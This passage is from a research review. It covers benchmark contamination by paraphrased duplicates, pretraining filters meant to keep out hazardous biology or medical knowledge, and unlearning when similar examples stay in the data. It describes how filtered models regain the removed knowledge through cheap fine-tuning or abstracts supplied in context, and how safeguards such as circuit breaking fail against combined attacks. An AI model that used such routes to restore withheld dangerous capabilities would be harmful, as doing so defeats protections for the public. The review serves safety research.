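| Exact duplicates | 87.9% / 87.3% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.8% / 86.2% | 39.2% / 36.2% | 55.1% / 53.6% |
| Similar items that are not duplicates | 68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

On MuSR, training on either exact or semantic duplicates of half the questions raised the model's score by about 20 points on both that half and the other half. On MBPP, exact duplicates helped mostly with the duplicated questions, which suggests memorization. Semantic duplicates gave a smaller gain on MBPP, but it was almost as large on the other half of the questions as on the duplicated half.

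The effect isn't universal. On ZebraLogic, training on paraphrased puzzles barely helped, and training on puzzles that combined new categories, reordered clues and paraphrasing reduced accuracy to about 28% on both halves. The researchers suggest that these changes took the puzzles too far from the originals. The model had already trained on about half of the ZebraLogic test, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to it.

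Spiesberger and colleagues call the main pattern "shallow generalization", meaning that training on some of a test's questions improves performance on its other questions, but not on other tests of the same general skill.

The last row of the table helps rule out the possibility that any extra training, or any text on a similar subject, would have raised the scores. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the passages in the Olmo 3 data with the highest cosine similarity to the test questions, leaving out duplicates. MuSR and MBPP scores hardly changed, and the ZebraLogic score fell. High embedding similarity was therefore not enough to produce the gain, so a filter that deletes everything above a loose similarity threshold may remove a lot of text that has no effect on the score.

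For MuSR, though, this control is weaker than it looks, because the Olmo 3 data contains nothing much like these mysteries. The closest passages had a similarity of only about 0.40. A better control would be new mysteries from the same program, with different culprits and clues. For the questions in the unseen half of the test, the training stories were such mysteries, and training on them raised accuracy on that half by 20 points.

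### Gains at the estimated natural rate

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested a more realistic rate of duplication. About 40% of the passages in the top 0.1% for MBPP were duplicates, which suggests that around 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP question. They applied this rate to MuSR, since the Olmo 3 data has no natural duplicates of it. They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates of 125 mysteries, four for each, leaving the other 125 mysteries without duplicates.

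They fine-tuned the base versions of Olmo 3 and two models from the Chinese company Alibaba on this mixture, and trained copies on the clean examples for comparison. After ten passes through the data, the models trained on the mixture were ahead by these margins:

| Model | Questions with duplicates | Questions without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
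| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

All six differences are statistically significant, but the Olmo result for questions without duplicates is the least certain (p = 0.037). Olmo showed no such gap after five passes, and the later gap arose partly because the model trained on clean data fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The Qwen models already showed significant gains on these questions after five passes. *soft contamination*, an earlier draft of the study on co-author Gavin Leech's website, gave a different estimate of the gain on questions without duplicates, 13 to 19 points.

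The rate is open to dispute. It comes from simple Python exercises, which many people and models have written before, and harder problems are likely to have fewer duplicates. It is also an extrapolation, since the search directly found only tens to a hundred duplicates per MBPP problem among some 350 million passages, and an average of a few per CodeForces problem, although the judge read only a small sample of the candidates. And because all 125 mysteries had duplicates, a single test accounted for 5% of the training data. The gain of 10 to 11 points is good evidence that a modest number of duplicates can raise scores on other questions, but much weaker evidence about how far real contamination has inflated any published score.

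### Whether deleting each question's variants would be enough

If the MuSR test had consisted only of the 125 mysteries without duplicates, a perfect semantic filter would have found no matches among the training stories and deleted nothing. The models would still have scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data.

The same results allow a rough estimate of what deleting a single question's duplicates would achieve. If the two halves were equally difficult, the gap between their gains is what a question's own duplicates added. For Olmo 3, that gap is 16.9 − 11.4 = 5.5 points, so about two thirds of the gain would remain after a developer deleted the four duplicates of one mystery and kept the rest. For the Qwen models, about three quarters would remain. This is an inference, since Spiesberger and colleagues added duplicates and did not test removing them.

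Deleting the variants of all 250 questions would be far more effective in this experiment, because it would remove every training story and therefore the gain. But a real corpus may contain many problems of the same type that match no test question, especially if developers write practice problems in the test's format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls writing such practice problems "benchmaxxing", and uses "benchleaking" for cases where the test questions themselves enter the training data. No search for duplicates can remove these practice problems, however well it recognizes paraphrases.

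Recent coding agents show signs of this kind of practice. To build a test called MaxxBench, researchers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from an existing test and updated the solutions to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The drops suggest that some of the agents' skill was specific to the original tasks, although the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

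### Leakage or learning

If a model is trained on 125 murder mysteries and gets better at solving 125 others, we could reasonably say it has learned something. People prepare for exams in the same way. Whether the gain counts as contamination depends on what the test is meant to measure. The higher score accurately reflects how well the model solves MuSR mysteries, but it is misleading if readers take it to show general reasoning ability.

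The evidence that the gains are shallow rests on control tests that have problems. The control for MuSR was True Detective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scored close to chance before and after fine-tuning. That test may have been too hard to register a real improvement, though Qwen3-8B did improve modestly on it. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that have little in common with logic puzzles. The closest match was HumanEval, the control for MBPP, since both ask for short Python programs. The skill did transfer there, and semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%.

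Fine-tuning on worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5, which solves 91.6% of the MuSR mysteries, raised Olmo 3's accuracy from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Some of this improvement may have come from imitating a stronger model's reasoning rather than from seeing the questions. When the researchers replaced the teacher with GPT-4.1 mini, which solves 84.0%, the fine-tuned model scored 81–83% instead of 86–87%, so most of the gain remained. Separating the two effects would require training a model on the same teacher's answers to unrelated reasoning problems.

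*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) argues that using knowledge of a test's tasks during training is not malpractice, unlike training on the test data, but that it distorts comparisons because some models have trained on those tasks more than others. Newer models seemed to score higher on MMLU than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. The advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for training on the task.

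Duplicates are often hard to distinguish from practice problems. Yang and colleagues found that a training question and a test question in GSM8K may differ in little more than names and numbers. In one pair, both questions say that when one person reaches a certain age, they will be half as old as a second person and twice as old as a third, and ask for the sum of the second and third people's current ages. The two questions have different answers, but the same method solves both. Yang and colleagues left open whether such pairs count as contamination. A developer who wants to know whether a model can do this kind of arithmetic might keep the training question, but one who wants to remove the ability would have to delete it and every other problem that teaches the same method.

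## Filtering hazardous knowledge before training

Some developers try to delete all training data that teaches a dangerous ability. They can't list every sentence to remove, because knowledge about biological weapons, for example, can appear in many different wordings across research papers, lecture notes and exam questions. So they filter by topic, using a classifier that estimates what each document is about.

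Rewording a text does not usually change its subject. If the unwanted subject were bridge failures, a good classifier would flag the Arden paraphrase as readily as the original report, and a multilingual one would also flag the German version. But any classifier misses some documents. Others pass because they are mostly about something else, such as a local history that mentions the cracked bearing in one paragraph. A model may also be able to infer a deleted fact from documents that the filter was right to keep.

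### A two-stage filter

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested topic filtering by training language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They targeted "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology related to biological threats but harmless in itself, and measured it with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test.

The first stage of their filter uses a list of 6,178 technical terms. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, extracted candidate terms from 15,231 papers on the target subjects, and the researchers dropped those that were too common in general biology. The filter keeps any document with fewer than two of the remaining terms without further checks, and about 92% of the documents in the main training data passed this way. In the second stage, a small language model called ModernBERT checks the other documents and clears those that share vocabulary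 with the target subjects but are about something else.

A classifier trained only on papers might have learned to recognize little besides papers, so O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. They added about 46,000 of these versions to the classifier's training examples. Rewrites also made up about two thirds of the relevant documents in the test set, and the list of terms alone caught 98% of all the relevant documents. Technical terms tend to survive rewriting because there is often no other way to say the same thing. A search for shared 13-grams would probably have missed many of the rewrites.

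The filter would have a harder time catching a plain-language explanation that avoided the listed terms. The training corpus was in English, so the results do not show how well the filter handles translations. The list had high recall, but more than half of the test documents it flagged were not about the target subjects.

### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text in the main stage, then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more scientific text in the final stage. The list of terms alone removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage and 9.36% from the final stage. When the classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage, the share removed from that stage fell to 4.96%.

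A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they never show the model the options together, and instead check which of the four answers it gives the highest probability.

| Filter in the main and final stages | Multiple choice | Without seeing the options | General knowledge (MMLU) |
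|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Terms only in both | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Terms only, then terms and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Terms and classifier in both | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when they weren't shown answer options, but roughly ten points better than chance on multiple choice. Either some knowledge had leaked through the filter, or the models had learned to spot likely answers. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

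A failed experiment gives some support to the second one. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write false versions of the papers and trained filtered models on them, hoping to replace any remaining knowledge with errors. But the models' scores on the hazardous subjects often rose. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the test.

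### Later training and search tools

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further on the missing subject. To simulate this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on two passes through the WMDP collection of 24,453 relevant papers, a total of 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning the subject for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models given safeguards only after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge.

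This protection is modest in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in computing time. Finding suitable text may be the greater obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material might be harder to collect.

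Filtering also does not stop a model from using text that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of relevant papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given each abstract with its question. A model with a search tool could also read a document that its developer had deleted from the training data, although the researchers note that a person with the same tool could find the document too.

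Circuit breaking, which is applied after training and disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, made the models much worse at using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection, but no combination withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

A company that keeps its model's weights private could take advantage of this weakness by training one filtered model for everyone and connecting it to a database of the missing material only for users it trusts.

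### Why filtering suits knowledge better than toxicity

Filtering out toxic text has worked less consistently. In earlier experiments by two other teams, models trained on less toxic data were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested one team's models and found that the filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

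They suggest that the difference lies in what the model has to learn. Scientific facts are precise, and a model can learn them only from the small share of documents that contain them. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge. A model trained without insults still learns the words for them, and it may be worse at recognizing insults as something to avoid. This is a hypothesis, since none of these studies filtered the same corpus for both kinds of content and compared the results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly reports that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

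A refusal experiment in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* fits the hypothesis. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from training data, then taught the models to refuse medical questions but answer others. Models trained with individual medical tokens removed learned this well, refusing medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but models trained without whole medical documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the task was easy for the token-filtered models because they only had to tell unfamiliar text from familiar text. Recognizing toxicity is harder because toxic text uses ordinary words that a model has seen in other contexts.

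### Medical passages in permitted documents

Rathi and Radford use GPT-2 as an example of how much a model can learn from short passages in documents about something else. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages, but some of them quoted a sentence or two of French, and the model picked up basic French from these quotations. A filter that removed French documents would have kept those pages, since each was almost entirely in English.

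To avoid this problem, Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens. They built a classifier that identifies medical tokens using the text on both sides, since "virus" means one thing in a medical article and another in a computer manual. In the milder version of the filter, medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them. In the stricter version, a placeholder also replaces each medical token in the input.

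They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted medical text. To express the damage, they compared the compute C that went into a filtered model with the compute C₀ that an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = C / C₀.

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with the stricter form of token filtering. This means the token-filtered model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

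The 7,000-fold slowdown is probably an extrapolation. Rathi and Radford scaled the amount of training text with model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the parameter count. The smallest model would then have used about 1/870 of the largest one's compute, which puts a 7,000-fold slowdown outside the range they tested. The gap between the two methods is better supported than the exact number. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored close to chance on two medical exams, but token filtering reduced the quality of answers to open-ended health questions much more than the other method did.

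Even a perfect document classifier would have to either keep the medical sentences in a travel guide or delete the whole guide. Lower accuracy alone does not explain the document classifier's disadvantage, since it scored 0.94 on F1 at labelling documents, while the token classifier scored 0.89 at labelling tokens.

Classifier errors also weaken token filtering. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A weak classifier can still work if the developer sets it to delete anything remotely suspicious, but the language model then loses more harmless knowledge and has to be larger to compensate.

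A more basic limit is that the classifier detects text containing medical knowledge, while the developer wants to remove text that improves medical ability. The two mostly overlap, but a topic filter would keep a statistics textbook that contains no medicine, even though it might make a model better at interpreting clinical trials.

### Suppressing a subject during training

Filtering only takes text away. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also use some of the deleted text to push the model away from the subject while it is still learning everything else. In simplified form, an ordinary training step on permitted text changes the parameters θ by

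θ ← θ − η∇L(permitted text),

which lowers the loss. After every 50 such steps, DETER adds one step in the opposite direction on medical text,

θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text),

which raises the loss. The constant c sets the strength of the push.

Glarou and Jaggi deleted the most medical documents in an educational web corpus until they had removed 20% of its tokens. They used the most medical quarter of the deleted text for the reverse steps. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, until it predicted held-out papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. These are the results for models with about one billion parameters:

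| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Increase in loss on medical questions | Increase in loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with DETER | 2.09 million | 4.09 | 0.59 |

The last two columns show losses before fine-tuning, relative to the unfiltered model. Unlearning damaged medical knowledge slightly more than DETER did, but its damage was far easier to repair. DETER also harmed biology knowledge less than either unlearning or token filtering did. The fine-tuning needed to undo DETER grew from 0.39 million tokens in the smallest model to 2.09 million in the largest.

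DETER might also help with documents that the filter misses. If training on two texts about the same subject changes the model's parameters in similar ways, a step away from one is also partly a step away from the other. In these experiments, the reverse steps made models worse at predicting PubMed papers and answering medical questions that were not part of the suppression data. However, Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the quality of the classifier, so they can't say how many missed documents suppression could make up for. A wrongly flagged document does more harm than it would under filtering alone, since the model may train against its content.

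Even the strongest result, 2.09 million tokens, is only 0.010% of the model's pretraining tokens. With longer fine-tuning, DETER's advantage over token filtering on medical questions disappeared, although it still outperformed document filtering.

The two studies' results also differ on how much harder token filtering is to undo than document filtering. Rathi and Radford's results imply that undoing it took nearly nine times as many tokens, but Glarou and Jaggi found a ratio of only about two. The models differed in size and the filters removed different amounts of text, so token filtering's advantage may depend heavily on the setup.

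### How much text a filter leaves behind

A filter with recall r on T relevant tokens leaves (1 − r)T in the corpus. We can estimate T roughly from the most lenient filter O'Brien and colleagues tried, which flagged 0.94% of the documents in their main training data. If those documents were of average length and covered the relevant material, T would be 0.94% of 500 billion tokens, or about 5 billion. The next table compares the number of relevant tokens that would remain with the amounts of fine-tuning text in the studies.

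| Recall | Relevant tokens left | Compared with 305 million (*Deep Ignorance* attack) | Compared with 2.09 million (DETER) | Compared with 0.10 million (document filtering) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 million | 1.6 times | 239 times | 5,000 times |
| 98% | 100 million | 0.3 times | 48 times | 1,000 times |
| 99.9% | 5 million | 0.02 times | 2.4 times | 50 times |

A filter would need a recall above 99.998% to leave fewer than 0.10 million tokens. Filtering can still help when it misses some hazardous text. The models in *Deep Ignorance* trained on whatever their filters missed, yet they scored no better than chance when tested without being shown the answer options. A model evidently learns much less from a token that a filter misses than from a token of fine-tuning text.

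One likely reason is that the 100 million leftover tokens would be scattered through the corpus, making up only one in every 5,000 tokens. Fine-tuning uses only relevant text and happens at the end, when no later training can overwrite the result. The leftovers are probably also less informative than average, because a document with only one term from the list may mention a hazardous subject without explaining it.

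The fine-tuning figures also measure different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted biomedical papers. A text of 0.10 million tokens is about as long as a novel, far too short to teach medicine. But it could lower the loss quickly by teaching a model the vocabulary and style of medical papers, or by helping it use medical knowledge that document filtering had failed to remove.

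The formula is still useful for comparing filters on the same corpus. Raising recall from 98% to 99% halves the hazardous text that remains. That extra recall may be necessary for larger models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that remain.

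### Inference from scattered evidence

Even a filter with perfect recall deletes only documents that a classifier can recognize as hazardous. Suppose it deletes every text that gives the reason for the Arden closure. An order for a replacement bearing, an engineer's timesheet and a notice about diverted buses may all remain, and together they suggest the reason even though none of them states it.

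Language models can connect separate pieces of information during training. In *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024), GPT-3.5 identified an unnamed city after training on its distances to other cities, although no single distance was enough to identify it.

This work followed a simpler experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023), summarized in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They fine-tuned a model on descriptions of invented chatbots, including a German-speaking one called Pangolin. When they prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German, although the training data had only described this behaviour. A description of a skill can therefore affect what a model does, not only what it can state.

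*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the idea to explanations, where a model uses facts from earlier training to infer what explains the examples it sees later. It also cites evidence that models absorb more from sources that have proved reliable than from unreliable ones. If that also happens in pretraining, a few leftover documents from a trusted source could have more effect than their length suggests.

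These experiments involved cities and invented chatbots, and the researchers wrote the training examples so that the answer could be found. Dangerous technical knowledge usually consists of many interdependent steps, and a web corpus does not contain thousands of matched clues for each step. The transformer that Zhang and Chen tested also struggled to combine facts, although models that reason in writing may do better.

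### Related sequences in biological models

Some of the clearest measurements of leakage from related data come from models that scientists train on genetic or protein sequences, instead of ordinary language, to predict how biological molecules behave. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* describes filtering as the usual safeguard for genome models, and developers typically exclude certain groups of viruses. Related organisms have similar sequences, which act much like paraphrases, and biologists' classifications already show how closely any two organisms are related.

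In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) studied Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. They fine-tuned it on all but one species in a group of closely related viruses, then measured how well it predicted the missing species. Within 50 fine-tuning steps, it predicted that species about as well as the harmless sequences in its original training data.

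They then left out a whole genus, the next level up in the classification. In one case, 1,000 steps reduced the model's prediction error by only about 20%, and in the other, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. Deleting a whole genus is therefore more effective than deleting a single species and keeping its close relatives, which would achieve little, much like deleting one Arden report and keeping its paraphrases.

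Wei and colleagues also tested whether Evo 2 contained knowledge of the excluded viruses before any fine-tuning. They used a small set of laboratory measurements to fit a simple predictor to the model's internal activations. The predictor did about as well on one task involving those viruses as a protein model trained without such exclusions. They conclude that the model already contained some of the excluded knowledge.

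That conclusion needs qualification, because the same kind of predictor reached about two thirds of Evo 2's score when fitted to an ordinary language model with no training on genomes. Much of the signal therefore came from the measurements and not from anything Evo 2 had learned. The protein model was also easy to match, since Maiwald and colleagues report that it does relatively poorly on viruses.

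Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models from scratch, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and varied how much data they excluded from training. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms, 4.8% of the data. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the data. In a 650-million-parameter model, the broad filter increased the prediction error on viral proteins about 1.6 times as much as the narrow one did. But the broad filter also removed proteins from many more viruses, so this comparison can't show how much the relatives alone contributed.

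When the researchers excluded only some viruses, performance fell mostly on the excluded families, which suggests that little knowledge leaks between distant relatives. But some general knowledge did transfer. The filtered models had never trained on a viral protein, but on one prediction task, making them larger improved their performance on viral proteins by 36% as much as it did for unfiltered models. Further training on laboratory data about non-viral proteins, which the filter would allow, also recovered part of the lost performance.

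Retraining on the excluded proteins reversed the filter's effects almost completely, for less than $80 of computing time even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues did not count the cost of collecting the sequences, because most are public. They suggest restricting access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. These tests measure how well models predict proteins, and nobody has established how such scores relate to the risk of real harm.

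### What developers say they filter

Companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to estimate how much hazardous text remains. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

For Beam, Reflection says it removed near-duplicates, sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and sensitive personal details. It says future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. It does not mention a separate filter for weapons knowledge or give a recall figure for the filters it used.

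One reason for the lack of detail may be that few developers can afford to test their filters properly. The direct test is to train the same model twice, once with the filter and once without. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends curating pretraining data to limit dangerous knowledge, but warns that the experiments are expensive, error-prone and slow to give results.

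Some researchers would rather keep the knowledge in the model and control access to it. In *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), the model learns to answer hazardous questions only when a special marker is present and to refuse otherwise. Only software controlled by the company running the model can add the marker. Documents that a filter would miss are less of a problem here, because the method doesn't depend on keeping the knowledge out of the model. But it offers little protection once people can download the model, because they can add the marker themselves.

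## Unlearning when similar examples stay in the data

A developer may not learn that a model was trained on the Arden report until the newspaper complains. By then it is too late to filter the training data, which tends to be the more durable method, so the developer has to retrain the model or apply an unlearning method to it. Both require a forget set, which may contain the original report but none of its paraphrases.

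### What unlearning methods change

Retraining leaves out only the forget set, so the new model still trains on every paraphrase that nobody listed.

Gradient ascent raises a finished model's loss on the forget set, using the same kind of reverse step that DETER takes during training. With enough steps, it ruins the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) limits this damage by easing off as it succeeds. For a question x with an unwanted answer y, it minimizes

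L = −(2/β) log σ(−β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))),

where π is the current model's probability for the answer, π₀ is the original model's, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and β is a constant. Differentiating this loss gives a gradient ascent step multiplied by 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β). With β = 1, the multiplier is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the answer has become ten times less likely, and 0.02 when it has become a hundred times less likely.

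*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) calls both methods "local" because they use only gradients from the forget set. Developers often add a second loss term to preserve performance on the retain set. If that set contains a paraphrase of a forget-set example, the second term trains the model to keep predicting the paraphrase.

A local method can still affect texts outside the forget set. Unlearning the Arden sentence should also weaken the model's memory of a paraphrase whose gradient points in a similar direction, but the method doesn't ensure that the gradients overlap enough for the model to forget the paraphrase.

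### Models trained on a target and its variants

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*Forgetting Similar Samples*, 2026) tested what happens when a training set contains many variants of an example to be removed. They built three image datasets from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Each had 500 images, including three to be removed (the targets) and five altered copies of each target. They made each copy by dividing the target into 2-by-2-pixel blocks and blacking out a random 30%, 10% or 5% of them, depending on the dataset.

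Their fourth dataset contained 5,000 questions and answers from a collection used in safety research. They chose 50 as targets and had a language model paraphrase each one 50 times, so paraphrases made up half the data.

For images, the researchers reconstructed training images from the model's parameters and used SSIM to measure their structural similarity to the target images. For text, they asked the model the original question and used ROUGE to measure how much wording its answer shared with the original answer.

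When the data contained no altered copies of a target image, retraining without the target meant that the recovered images no longer looked like it. When altered copies stayed in the data, the recovered images still closely resembled the target, and the copies themselves were as easy to recover as before. Fine-tuning the model on changed labels, which takes less computation than retraining, gave similar results.

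The retraining data still contained practically the whole target image, which helps explain the result for retraining. On MNIST, the chance that all five copies are missing a given block is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. A digit has 196 blocks, so on average fewer than one is missing from every copy.

Xu and colleagues applied eight variations on four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, to language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. After the models unlearned a target, their answers to the paraphrased questions usually scored lower than before unlearning but higher than before the models had trained on the dataset. The models also tended to remember more of the target itself when its paraphrases had been in the training data.

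The researchers did not retrain the language models without the targets, because of the cost. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the scores whether the methods removed less than retraining would have. A model retrained on 50 paraphrases of an answer would probably also do well on the original question.

ROUGE can also overestimate or underestimate how well unlearning has worked, as *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) shows with examples. Like Jaccard similarity, it can score a contradiction higher than a correct paraphrase.

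In another test, Xu and colleagues trained models on the targets without any paraphrases, unlearned the targets, and then asked the paraphrased questions. The models still answered them better than they had before training. The researchers attribute this to similar examples left in the training data, but they had added none in this test. More likely, the unlearning methods suppressed the answer to one wording of the question and left much of what the model had learned in place.

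### Widening the forget set

Xu and colleagues also tried deleting the target image along with the most similar images in the dataset, then retraining. The recovered images looked less like the target as they deleted more of these similar images, and bore little resemblance to it once all five were gone. On Fashion-MNIST, deleting five extra images lowered accuracy by only 0.5%.

For text, the method was to generate new paraphrases of each target and unlearn them together with the original, while adding random noise to the model's internal representations. Scores on the paraphrased questions fell to about their level before training, with little change in general ability. Noise without the extra paraphrases was hard to tune and often left the unlearning incomplete. The approach is practical because a developer can write paraphrases of the Arden report without having to find the ones already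 in the corpus.

### The mutual-information argument

Xu and colleagues support their case with a theorem about how similar examples share influence. They define the influence of an example xⱼ on a model M as their mutual information I(xⱼ; M), which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For two similar examples, they state that

I(xⱼ; M | xᵢ) < I(xⱼ; M).

In words, xⱼ tells us less about the model once we know xᵢ. The proof splits the influence into two parts,

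I(xⱼ; M) = I(xⱼ; M | xᵢ) + I(xⱼ; xᵢ; M),

and the inequality follows if the last term, the information that all three share, is positive. The researchers assert that it is positive because the examples are similar. But this three-way term can be zero or negative, even for very similar examples.

Suppose two news reports each blame either a bearing or a cable, both causes are equally common, and the reports agree 90% of the time. Suppose a model learns only whether they agree. One report alone then gives no information about the model, since the chance of agreement is 90% for either cause. But if we already know what the other report says, the first one determines whether they agree, so it provides 0.47 bits of information about the model. The three-way term is therefore −0.47 bits, and the inequality is reversed.

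A model that learned only what the reports had in common would give a positive term, which is probably closer to what happens with paraphrases. The gradient comparisons by Kazdan and colleagues support this for capable models. So the conclusion may often be true, but the theorem assumes the overlap it should prove.

Another problem with the definition is that mutual information measures association and not cause. If a newspaper publishes another report on the Arden closure after a model has finished training, that report will have information in common with the model. Under this definition, the report has "influenced" the model, although the model never trained on it.

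### How much influence has to go

Xu and colleagues hold that unlearning should remove all of an example's influence, including any that remains through similar examples, and conclude that even retraining without the example can fail. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues, 2026) uses the more common standard, which compares unlearning with retraining, so retraining meets it by definition.

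An experiment in that study shows why a retrained model can classify deleted examples correctly without a leak. The researchers trained an image classifier on 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, then trained another without 5,000 of them, chosen at random. The first model classified all 5,000 correctly. The second classified 86.32% of them correctly, compared with 85.91% of test images that neither model had trained on. With samples of this size, chance could explain the 0.41-point gap.

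The retrained model therefore treated the deleted photographs like photographs it had never seen. It could recognize a deleted picture of a ship because it had learned about ships from other pictures. A developer who brought its accuracy on the deleted photographs down to zero would make it worse at them than at other unseen photographs, and that difference would reveal which ones had been deleted.

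A model can meet the retraining standard and still expose the person who asked for deletion. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who retrains a model without one person's data but keeps the data of similar people. A user who gives the model that person's address and demographic details may then get an accurate guess about the person's health. Xu and colleagues argue that European privacy law requires complete removal of an example's influence, but Bogen and colleagues say it is still unsettled how the law's right to erasure applies to trained models.

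A wider forget set is also hard to define. Deleting everything about spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue might stop an image generator from drawing Spiderman, but it would remove far more than intended.

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a third definition. When the forget set contains offensive or biased material, the aim may be to make the model perform as badly as possible on that set, even if a model retrained without it would do better.

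Much of this dispute is about which examples belong in the forget set. The masked digits were close copies of the targets, so a developer who wanted the pictures gone should have included the masked copies in the forget set. Once Xu and colleagues deleted those too, ordinary retraining worked. The ship photographs are different because the model's success came from a general ability that the developer presumably wanted to keep.

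### Traces that a retrained model does not have

Some unlearning methods also fall short of the retraining standard in ways that ordinary tests miss. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, made tiny changes to images in the forget set and compared how often unlearned and retrained models still recognized them. For an image with label y, they define residual knowledge as

r = Pr[unlearned model answers y] / Pr[retrained model answers y],

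where both probabilities are over random small changes to the image. A ratio above 1 means that the unlearned model recognizes the altered versions more often than it should.

On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the images in the forget set showed residual knowledge under changes of about 0.03 in size, too small for a person to notice. The unlearned and retrained models may give the same answer for the original image, so a test that uses only the forget set would miss the difference. Similar examples in the retain set can't explain the difference, because the retrained model learned from them too.

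Hsu and colleagues also prove that disagreement between the two models near a given image is "inevitable" in high dimensions, but the result is weaker than that word suggests, and the experiments are much better evidence that the problem matters. The proof places all inputs on a sphere and assumes that the models agree on at most half of its surface. Even then, the probability of disagreement that it guarantees is at most 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), where ε and δ are the limits in the formal definition of unlearning. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that is about 3 in 100,000.

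Their remedy fine-tunes the model to do well on the retain set and badly on slightly altered versions of the forget set. On CIFAR-10, it came closer to the retrained model on average than the other methods they tested, but it misclassified too many of the forget-set images, 14.6% compared with 9.5% for the retrained model.

### Training order and the depth of forgetting

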